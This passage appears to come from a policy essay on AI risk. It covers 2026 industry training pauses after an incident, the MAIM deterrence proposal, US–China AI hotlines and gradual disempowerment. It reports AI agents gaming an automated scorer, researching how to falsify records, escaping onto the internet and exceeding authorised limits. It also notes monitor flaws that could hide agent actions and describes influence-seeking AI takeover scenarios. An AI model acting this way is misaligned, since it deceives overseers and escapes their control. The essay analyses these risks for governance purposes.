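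This evidence gives Kluth's point only limited support. The agents were trying to trick an automatic scorer, not the people at OpenAI, and they had no plan for an opponent who fought back.

### The pauses of 2026

The response to the attack is an imperfect test of whether warning shots work, because several of those who responded had already wanted to act. In June Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for the government to intervene against the release of risky models, and President Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before release. In July nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to begin planning for a coordinated slowdown. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

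In August OpenAI paused part of the training of the models it meant to release next, and moved staff to safety work. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thought the whole frontier looked "sort of paused", though the companies had made no formal agreement. The pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI wrote on 26 August that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It started that run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

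On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to match that step, and that Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, was more skeptical and suggested that a race costing billions may not be the best sales pitch.

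The same month, another OpenAI research model got onto the internet, this time through a configuration error. OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out so that staff could fix the flaws they found, then restarted training on 1 October with internet access barred. By late November OpenAI had released a successor, Astra 6.2, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026).

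Anthropic's pause came last. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) adds that smaller research projects continued and that Amodei denied that a safety incident had caused the delay. He wanted stronger safeguards first, and Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to work on them. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. OpenAI had also suggested that companies track progress by publishing how well their models predict text.

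None of this shows that AI progress slowed overall. In early November, ABC News reported a claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026).

### A voluntary accord

Trump refused to slow AI down. Kluth quotes his view that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that the accord has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by another law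 firm, Crowell & Moring, interprets it as a turn towards lighter regulation than Trump's June order, which would mean that the government's policy became weaker after the attack.

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies that signed the accord agreed on 3 December to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim to" have their board committees meet by that date. In September, the US and China also announced a channel for AI incidents.

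The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, is investigating several AI companies. Baker Botts links the investigation to the summer's break-ins, but Axios reported in September that it began before OpenAI disclosed its role in them. The investigation could compel executives to testify, unlike the accord.

### Did the warning shot work?

On a hopeful reading, a visible failure led to correction within weeks. OpenAI admitted responsibility the day after it discovered its role, let outsiders investigate and published an account of its mistakes. It now monitors the reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests. A short pause isn't a failure if its purpose is to repair something. NORAD also kept operating after its 1979 false alarm while engineers built a separate test centre.

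On the other reading, the correction was voluntary and brief. Platformer points out that no law required OpenAI to disclose so much. Jagannathan (2026), in *Why AI should worry us more than nukes*, doubts that companies will keep disclosing such incidents once there are many more of them and millions of agents are at work. OpenAI also decided for itself when its models were safe enough to train again. In October, METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its product safeguards, but they had not verified this.

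The record up to early December supports the hopeful reading for OpenAI's security and the sceptical one for the pace of AI. OpenAI repaired particular faults, but a different fault caused the next incident within months, as had happened at NORAD. The companies restarted the training they had paused, except for Anthropic's next model, and the attack had led to no binding American rule. Amodei now argues that voluntary steps are not enough. In his second essay on pacing, published with the November delay, he calls for a law that would require companies to assess risks before each new training run and let a regulator ban the release of a dangerous model.

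Such a law would still depend on someone noticing when things go wrong. People could reconstruct the July attack because the agents made little effort to hide it from them. The agents did research ways to falsify their records, but only to deceive the scorer. Cotra isn't sure that another warning as clear will come before it is too late.

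## Deterrence and hotlines: two nuclear remedies proposed for AI

A law like the one Amodei wants would bind companies in one country but would not stop a rival government from continuing to race. A treaty between the two countries could take years to negotiate. During the Cold War, the superpowers also had two ways to limit the danger that needed no inspectors. Each threatened to destroy the other if attacked, and they set up ways to talk before a misunderstanding became a war. Researchers and officials have now proposed both for AI.

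### Mutual assured destruction

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each of two nuclear states could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither can gain by attacking first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how MAD developed. In the 1940s and 1950s the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union and tried to keep its lead. As the lead shrank, planners turned to a secure second strike, meaning forces that could survive an attack and retaliate. By the early 1960s much of the American advantage had gone, and strategists concluded that neither side could win a nuclear war. In the late 1960s McNamara defined the necessary retaliation as killing a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry.

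The threat works only if, among other conditions, the attack is recognisable, so that both sides know what will bring retaliation. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, counts this clear red line among the things that make MAD work. Exploding a nuclear weapon over a city undeniably crosses it.

The victim must also know who attacked. Satellites can see where a ballistic missile was launched, but a bomb hidden in a cargo ship might leave no such trace.

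Deterrence requires that enough of the victim's forces survive to retaliate. This is why submarines matter so much, and why the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. A country that could shoot down a weakened retaliation might be tempted to strike first, so better defences could make war more likely.

Finally, the enemy must believe the threat. A country may well retaliate when its own cities have been attacked, but its promise to risk them for an ally is harder to believe. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, asked in 1961 whether the Americans would trade New York for Paris. France had tested its first nuclear bomb the year before and went on to build its own nuclear force.

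### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed an AI version of MAD with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran a company that supplies AI training data. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, states deter a rival from trying to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the project.

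The argument is that a country that built and controlled a superintelligence might dominate all the others, and if it lost control, everyone might suffer. Other governments therefore have a reason to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or fail. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an advantage that nobody could overcome.

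The sabotage would come in steps. Spies would first find out what the rival was doing. Agents or hackers could then covertly degrade a training run, for example by corrupting the data or making the chips fail. If that didn't work, the state could openly hack the data centre's computers or power supply, and then bomb the building. A government that expects this should see little point in trying to race ahead, and none can do so safely if several can sabotage one another.

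Hendrycks and his co-authors thought in 2025 that the world was already close to this situation, because states can sabotage one another's data centres. To make it stable, they advised governments to tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them to avoid panic.

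Under MAD, a state carries out its threat after it has been attacked, when it has little left to protect, but under MAIM it must attack first, in peacetime, to prevent something that has not happened yet.

### How likely sabotage has to be

A small calculation shows what the threat requires. Suppose that a successful race for superintelligence is worth *G* to a state, that sabotage would cost it *L*, and that holding back is worth nothing either way. If *s* is the chance that a rival sabotages the project, racing is worth on average

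(1 − *s*)*G* − *sL*.

The state does better by holding back when this is below zero, which happens when

*s* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

With *G* = 100 and *L* = 50, the chance of sabotage must be more than two thirds. The larger the prize compared with the damage, the more certain the sabotage has to be. If a state could rebuild easily and *L* was only 10, the threshold would rise to 91%.

For sabotage to succeed, the rival has to detect the project in time, decide to act, and carry out an attack that works. If each step has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, *s* is about 73%, which is just high enough to deter the state in the example. At 85% each, *s* falls to about 61% and the state races.

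The assumption that holding back is worth nothing also matters. Let *r* be what the state expects from restraint. It is deterred only if

*s* > (*G* − *r*)/(*G* + *L*).

A government that fears a secret rival project expects to lose by waiting. If *r* is −40, the threat of sabotage deters it only when sabotage is more than 93% likely. If the government instead trusts its rival to hold back too and expects to share some of the benefits, *r* might be +20, and a 53% chance is enough. Schelling made the same point about threats in general, that a warning not to take another step works only if the person who stops can expect to be left alone.

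The numbers are invented, and nobody could measure *G* for a technology that doesn't exist. The calculation also treats the state as a single decision-maker. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI companies may give too little weight to national interests, so a company might race even when its government would rather not risk the sabotage.

### Red lines, hidden projects and escalation

Critics of MAIM doubt that *s* would be high enough, or fear what would happen if it were. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, accepts MAIM's account of why states would feel threatened. But it doubts that deterrence would be effective or stable, because the red lines are unclear, nobody could monitor them, and rivals might not believe the threat.

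The red line is hard to draw because a bid for superintelligence looks like ordinary AI development until late in the process. Companies train larger models all the time, and the same data centre can serve customers and train new systems. One possible line is AI that carries out AI research with no people involved, since this could speed up progress beyond anyone's control. But companies automate research gradually, and officials could argue for months over whether an engineer who approves a system's plans still counts as involved.

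Even a clear line would be hard to monitor. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that tracking a rival's progress would be harder than the proposal assumes. A satellite can photograph a data centre and measure its heat, but it can't show what the chips are computing. It also can't detect a better training method, which can fit on a few pages. A state might therefore miss a real bid or attack a harmless project by mistake.

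In 2025 Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed making data centres more transparent, which addresses part of this objection. A state with nothing to hide gains by showing it, because its rival is then less likely to attack by mistake. But the state that most needs watching has the strongest reason to keep its best work elsewhere. Transparency would also show an enemy where to strike, as Baruch's first step would have done, and expose valuable commercial secrets.

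*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the case for rushing to build AI that matches people in every area, is more favourable to deterrence than the other critiques. It argues that deterrence is worth pursuing, especially if good evidence emerged that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage was near. Mutual deterrence leads each side to slow the other down, whereas in an ordinary race each speeds up to avoid losing. But the paper also argues that sabotage is implausible as a way to halt AI progress for good, and it describes a risk of military escalation. If companies made their systems very hard to hack, a state could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

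That warning is the most serious of the objections, because a missile aimed at a data centre looks the same on radar as one aimed at a missile silo. The officers on duty would have minutes to work out which it was. Building data centres far from cities, as advised, would save lives in such an attack, but it wouldn't help those officers much, since most missile silos are far from cities too.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the urge to sabotage would exist with or without the proposal. They see the choice as one between sabotage that nobody has planned for and a deterrence regime with measures to keep it stable. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks rejecting MAIM would make states safe from sabotage, but it is weaker as a prediction that states would act, because governments have let rivals build decisive weapons before. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb for four years and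 did not attack the Soviet programme. In the early 1960s American officials discussed a strike on China's nuclear sites, decided against it, and watched China test a bomb in 1964. Superintelligence might frighten leaders more than the bomb did, but they would be less sure that it was coming.

### Salami tactics

Schelling described how a threat can be defeated by advancing in steps so small that none of them justifies carrying it out, a tactic that fits AI closely. He called this "salami tactics", a phrase usually credited to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian communist leader who removed his opponents a slice at a time after the Second World War. Schelling's example was a child whose parents have told him not to go into the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little further, and his parents never find a moment when he has clearly disobeyed.

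Suppose that a state would lose 1,000 if a rival built superintelligence, and would lose 50 through retaliation and reduced trade if it attacked the rival's project. The rival carries out thirty training runs, each of which raises its chance of success by two percentage points. Waiting through one more run gives the state an expected loss of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, which is less than 50, so it waits. If it reasons the same way at every run, it never attacks, and by the end the rival's chance of success has risen by sixty percentage points, an expected loss of 600 for the state.

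A sensible government would see that the steps add up, but it would still have to choose a day to attack, and its allies could reasonably ask why it hadn't attacked a month earlier. In *R* + *D* < *N*, small steps increase *R* because no step looks like the danger itself, and they increase *D* because people argue about each one.

Schelling thought that some lines hold because everyone can see them. Governments have kept to a rule of using no nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and a rule that allowed small ones would have been much harder to keep. An arbitrary line can also work if both sides agree on it in advance, as drivers accept a speed limit although nothing special happens at that speed. A limit on the computing power of a training run would be this kind of arbitrary line, if inspectors could check it.

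The state making the threat can also respond in small steps. If covertly spoiling one training run does it only 5 units of harm, it is worth doing to prevent a step that would do it 20. MAIM allows for this, since its first steps are covert and do little harm to the state taking them. But covert sabotage may not deter anyone. Around 2009 a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and for a time Iranian engineers seem to have blamed faulty equipment. Iran lost time, but it could not be deterred by a punishment it had not recognised, and it went on enriching uranium.

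### What hotlines and naval rules achieved

Confidence-building measures require less of rivals than deterrence does. They are voluntary steps, such as a hotline or advance notice, that lower the risk of war by misunderstanding. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, stresses that they have no enforcement and would neither restrain AI development nor change the balance of power. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, because countries are still working out what they want from AI in their own defence. They see confidence-building measures as a tool that governments could use sooner.

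The best-known hotline came out of the Cuban missile crisis. Letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes took half a day to get through, including coding and translation, and Khrushchev resorted to broadcasting messages on Moscow radio. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, partly because written messages are harder to misunderstand than speech. Operators sent test messages around the clock to keep it ready.

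The hotline's first serious use was during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, the United States sent carrier aircraft towards the scene. President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to investigate. Without the message, Soviet officers might have thought America was joining the war.

During the Cold War, American and Soviet naval ships followed each other closely, crossed each other's paths and practised attacks on each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, use agreed signals, and not aim guns or missile launchers at its ships. Officers from the two navies also met every year to review incidents. The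 agreement did not limit the number of ships or where they could sail, and it did not cover submerged submarines. It also could not prevent deliberate confrontations, such as the one in 1988 when two Soviet ships bumped American warships that had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea.

A hotline message is useful only if it gives the receiver some reason to believe it, since an attacker could also call and claim that the attack was an accident. Suppose that Chinese officials find an American AI agent in a power company's network and think there is a 20% chance that the attack is deliberate. An American official calls at once and provides records that Chinese engineers can check. If American officials would do this in 90% of real accidents but only 30% of deliberate attacks, the odds of a deliberate attack fall from 1 in 4 to 1 in 12, and the probability from 20% to about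 8%. If attackers were just as likely to provide equally convincing records, the probability would stay at 20%.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China made their first notable promise about AI in November 2024, when President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The statement covered only nuclear use and included no way to verify compliance.

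The next step came in September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face. China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade talks, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese one. When Xi visited Washington later that week, he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House described much the same agreement but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

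The governments did not agree to slow down. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying that America is "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to share its technology with a country it was ahead of. That attitude is compatible with a hotline, since the Soviet Union and the United States kept building missiles after they set up theirs in 1963.

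The channel still needed rules about when to use it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into the other country's computers. OpenAI's agents had already broken into an Australian government data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would answer at each end. 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, called in its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* for the November talks to define a major risk, set deadlines for reporting one, and set consequences for a government that fails to report.

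Triolo also pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. In the July attack, OpenAI did not discover its own role until nine days after the break-in began. If the agents had entered a Chinese company's servers instead, China could have called Washington on the first day, and nobody there could have explained what was happening.

A hotline also doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, and his ministry later said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before a crisis. Soviet and American naval officers did this by meeting every year, whatever else their governments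 were quarrelling about.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him more narrowly, as saying that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this understanding. In the Chinese account, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It also raises the question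 of whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm every strike.

The understanding covers far more than the 2024 promise and is much vaguer. An official can tell whether a person ordered the use of a nuclear weapon. But the understanding has no text, so the two governments can't be sure they mean the same thing by a "major" operation, and neither could easily accuse the other of breaking the agreement.

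It is unconfirmed whether the officials' dialogue due in November took place. Bessent said on 10 November that the American side was preparing for it and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, reported that both governments had set the date for 27 November. A caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the meeting as due that month. The leaders did discuss AI in Shenzhen, but officials would still need to settle who staffs a hotline and what counts as an incident.

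### When there is no event to report

Sabotage and hotlines both depend on somebody detecting an event. For example, spies find a secret training run, or engineers find an agent in a hospital's network, and a government then knows whom to threaten or call. Preparing these responses in advance shortens *D*, because officials have already decided what to do, but the preparations are of little use if *R* never comes.

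If ministries, banks and newspapers in both countries gradually handed their work to AI, no single purchase would be a bid for superintelligence and no agent would have broken into any system, so a rival government would have no sensible target. China could hardly threaten to bomb American banks for relying too much on software, especially if Chinese banks did the same. Fear of falling behind the rival might make matters worse by giving ministries a reason to automate faster.

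Wang, who helped devise MAIM and now leads Meta's AI work, seems worried about this kind of outcome too. In an essay of 22 November, quoted by VOA, he wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. The threat he proposed in 2025 could deter a government from building a superintelligence in secret, but it could not stop people from gradually handing over decisions to systems they had bought openly.

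Fujimoto and Benz include gradual disempowerment among the military risks that they think arms control could address. The November understanding shows how difficult that would be. Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly specify which decisions humans must make. An officer working ten hours a day has two minutes to review each target if a system proposes 300 a day, but only twelve seconds if it proposes 3,000. A person is involved in every decision in both cases, so an army could obey such a rule while its officers lost most of their influence over whom it killed.

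Confidence-building measures might help because they can include regular meetings. The yearly naval meetings took place whether or not there had been a crisis, so officers could review many small incidents together and see whether things were getting worse. American and Chinese officials could likewise compare yearly figures on how often commanders reject an AI system's advice, or how long a power grid could run without AI, which would make a slow change easier to recognise. But a government that published these figures would also reveal to its rival which services would fail if someone attacked the AI, so it might prefer to show them only to its own auditors or parliament.

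## Gradual disempowerment: losing influence through ordinary choices

An officer with twelve seconds to review each target has lost most of his influence, although nobody intended to take it from him. Gradual disempowerment would extend this loss of influence from the army to the rest of society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen even if AI improves only in small steps.

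Their argument starts with why institutions serve ordinary people as well as they do. People steer institutions on purpose when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that institutions depend on people. A company needs staff and customers, a state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a newspaper needs readers. An institution can treat these people only so badly before it loses them. Nobody designed this limit, and it is easy to overlook because no society has ever lived without it.

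If AI can do the work, institutions need people less, and votes and strikes lose force. Institutions may then drift away from what people want. Where they already reward something harmful, such as addictive entertainment, AI could supply it more effectively. As one institution drifts, it makes it easier for others to drift too. Eventually, people could lose the ability to control resources or influence outcomes, and might not even be able to feed themselves. If this loss were permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

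### Workers, audiences and soldiers

In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People therefore do most of the producing and most of the buying, and their wages fund much of what they buy. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and workers moved to others. A calculator did the arithmetic, but someone still had to know which calculation to do. AI might do both, and displaced workers might then have no other tasks to move to.

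Kulveit and colleagues outline a path, based on economic simulations, in which wages first rise as AI makes the remaining human work more valuable, then collapse shortly before the last tasks are automated. On that path, workers could not judge from rising pay whether their position was safe.

The outcome could be mild or severe. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even grow richer, but they make a shrinking share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to survive because companies run by AI outbid them for land and energy. Food might then be expensive even though entertainment costs almost nothing.

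Kulveit and colleagues apply the theory of evolution to culture. When ideas spread from person to person, an ideology that ruined its followers usually disappeared when their community failed, which limited the damage. If AI systems write, spread and consume most culture, an idea could thrive without human followers. Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted its conversations online, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and unrelated models can now adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting.

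This is the least convincing part of the argument. Sydney spread because people found it fascinating, so it still depended on a human audience. An idea that only machines pass on remains hypothetical.

The argument about the state has more historical support. Governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order. AI could supply a government with revenue, surveillance and armed force, and so remove its reasons to keep the population on its side.

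The nearest precedent is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on its citizens' work, and so has less reason to listen to them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison but overstates it, claiming that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty and naming Saudi Arabia and Oman among its examples. Most Saudis and Omanis are not destitute. Their governments give them subsidies and public jobs but little say in how the country is run, which is closer to relative disempowerment. Norway also became rich from oil but remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before the oil arrived. These cases suggest that a state can ignore people it doesn't need, but is less likely to if its institutions were already strong. This supports the paper's proposal that governments pass a tax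 on AI before they lose the incentive to do so.

### Why nobody has to plan it

Suppose a company replaces 100 clerks with AI and saves £3 million a year. The clerks have less to spend, but they spent little of their pay at that company, so other businesses bear nearly all of the loss. If every company does the same, they all lose customers. No company could prevent this by keeping its own clerks, because it would have higher costs than its rivals and lose its customers anyway.

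Ministries and armies face a similar choice when they fear falling behind another country. Individuals face it too, once their friends and employers do everything through AI and opting out becomes lonely or expensive. Each decision is reasonable, and the AI does what its owner asked. Much safety research aims to make individual systems obey their designers, but Kulveit and colleagues conclude that this would not be enough to prevent people from losing influence.

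Some people would stop preparing for work that AI might take over. A student who expects AI to handle contracts in ten years has little reason to train as a lawyer, and a firm that expects the same has little reason to train her. The shortage of young lawyers would then push the firm towards AI, even if AI turned out to be less capable than expected.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how the process could work inside a single institution. Managers treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and find ways around it. Each time they do, staff get less practice at judging, until they lack the expertise and standing to contest the AI's decisions, even though they keep their titles and citizens can still vote.

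People would probably first encounter gradual disempowerment through teams of humans and AI. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, workers will compete with pairs of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. Such pairs might be more productive than unaided people but produce work that fits human values less well. If they won contracts anyway, that kind of work would spread. *Who's in Charge?* distinguishes this from simple deference, such as a patient following good medical advice, which involves no loss of control.

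Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence institutions have on one another, which people usually rely on as a check, can do harm as easily as good. They cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its profits to sway governments and public attitudes. Attempts to protect one institution can also expose another. For example, the state gains economic power over people when it supports those who have lost their wages, and gains power over what people read when it protects them from manipulative AI.

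The tobacco case shows that companies can sway a state, but many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily, banned the advertising and restricted where people could smoke. They were slow, and millions died in the meantime, yet the doctors, voters and officials who forced the change still had enough influence to do it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people might not have that influence next time.

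### Twenty years of falling wages' share

A calculation shows how a series of modest changes could shift power. Suppose that workers begin with 60% of national income and that their share falls by 7% of its value every year. After *t* years it is

60% × 0.93^*t*,

which reaches 15% in about 19 years. The largest drop comes in the first year, when the share falls by 4.2 percentage points. Suppose also that the government taxes wages at 30% and all other income at 15%.

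| Year | Workers' share of income | Tax revenue as a share of income | Share of tax revenue that comes from wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 24.0% | 75% |
| 5 | 41.7% | 21.3% | 59% |
| 10 | 29.0% | 19.4% | 45% |
| 15 | 20.2% | 18.0% | 34% |
| 19 | 15.1% | 17.3% | 26% |

The government could bring revenue back to 24% in year 19 by taxing other income at about 23% instead of 15%. But wages would then supply only 19% of revenue, so the government would depend on workers even less than before.

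Workers would also lose bargaining power. In a competitive economy, when people do 1% less work, output falls by roughly 1% multiplied by labour's share of income. A strike by a tenth of the workforce would therefore cut output by about 6% in the first year and about 1.5% in year 19. The few people who still ran ports or power stations might keep much more leverage than this suggests.

Workers might not feel poorer if the economy grew fast enough. At 8% annual growth, total wages would be about 9% higher after 19 years, while the economy would be more than four times as large. At 3% growth, total wages would fall by more than half, and workers would clearly notice.

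Economists would notice the change in either case. The share has been so stable that a drop of 4.2 points in one year would astonish them. Deciding what to conclude from it would be harder, because in the fast-growing version pay is still rising and no particular year stands out as the time to act. The example also uses income to measure influence, though income is only a partial measure of it.

### Failure without a coup, and failure after a shock

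Kulveit and colleagues build on *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano rejected the usual picture of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. In the first half, he traces the trouble to the fact that machine learning works best on goals that are easy to measure. A police force that wants fewer reported crimes can prevent crime or discourage people from reporting it. A system that searches through thousands of strategies will find the ones that lower the number of reports, whether or not they make anyone safer.

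For a while people would notice such failures and choose better measures. Christiano expects this to become too hard as the systems grow more complex. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals.

The second half describes a faster failure. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence and behave well only while that helps them gain it. Society would come to depend on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed at once. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures. Control might also be lost quietly, with generals giving an order that automated forces ignore. Christiano adds that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one as a warning.

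In both halves, the AI systems pursue the wrong goals. The outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe can happen without that fault, so better engineering would do less to prevent it, and their case depends more on claims about politics and economics, which nobody can test in a laboratory.

Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, set in 2040, has visible harms and a violent end. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Universal basic income has failed because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it. Faked images and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals have used household devices to attack power grids and communications. The United States and China lead separate economic blocs.

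Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets. People riot, and years of disinformation make it hard to restore order. Hospitals and communication networks fail as their AI systems face conditions they were never built for. Governments are too busy with crises at home to help one another, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may not recover.

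People in Kasirzadeh's scenario know their society is in trouble long before the blackout, though they may not know how fragile it has become. A disempowered society might have honest news, reliable electricity and low crime, and never collapse. Her scenario requires AI to cause a great deal of damage, whereas gradual disempowerment could happen because AI works well. Backup power, secure devices and better-regulated markets might prevent the collapse she describes, but they would do little to stop people from handing decisions over to AI.

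Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, as the Covid-19 pandemic showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. Her answer explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent. Supply chains and economies recovered from the pandemic, for example.

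### Decades or a few years

"Gradual" means that the loss happens in many steps, however long they take. In the wage example, if the share fell by 14% a year instead of 7%, it would go from 60% to 15% in about nine years. At 30% a year it would take less than four, but the share would fall 18 points in the first year, which no government could mistake for an ordinary year.

Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure how far gradual disempowerment has gone. Statisticians could record AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, count the major company decisions made mainly by AI, and track how much popular entertainment people still make. They could also measure how complicated laws have become, as a rough guide to whether citizens can understand them.

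Indicators that are easier to measure need careful interpretation. A survey of how many firms use AI counts a bakery that drafts emails with a chatbot in the same way as a bank that lets AI approve loans. A fall in the employment of young workers could be an early sign that AI is replacing people, because firms can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. It could also reflect high interest rates or too many students choosing subjects that employers don't need. Researchers can partly separate these causes by comparing young workers in jobs that AI can do with older workers in the same jobs and with young workers in other jobs. Even a clear result about employment would not show who makes the decisions.

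The share of AI research that AI leads may matter most for speed, since AI that improves AI could shorten every later step. But the companies doing the research also produce the figures, and an AI that "leads" a project may still be working on a question that a person chose. In a November 2026 statement, quoted in full in Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for its Claude models to build successive frontier models with no meaningful human supervision. According to Mowshowitz, the safety organisation Apollo Research has called for reports to the government on how much AI research companies have automated. These reports would be more useful than a survey of adoption because they would show officials where people were no longer involved.

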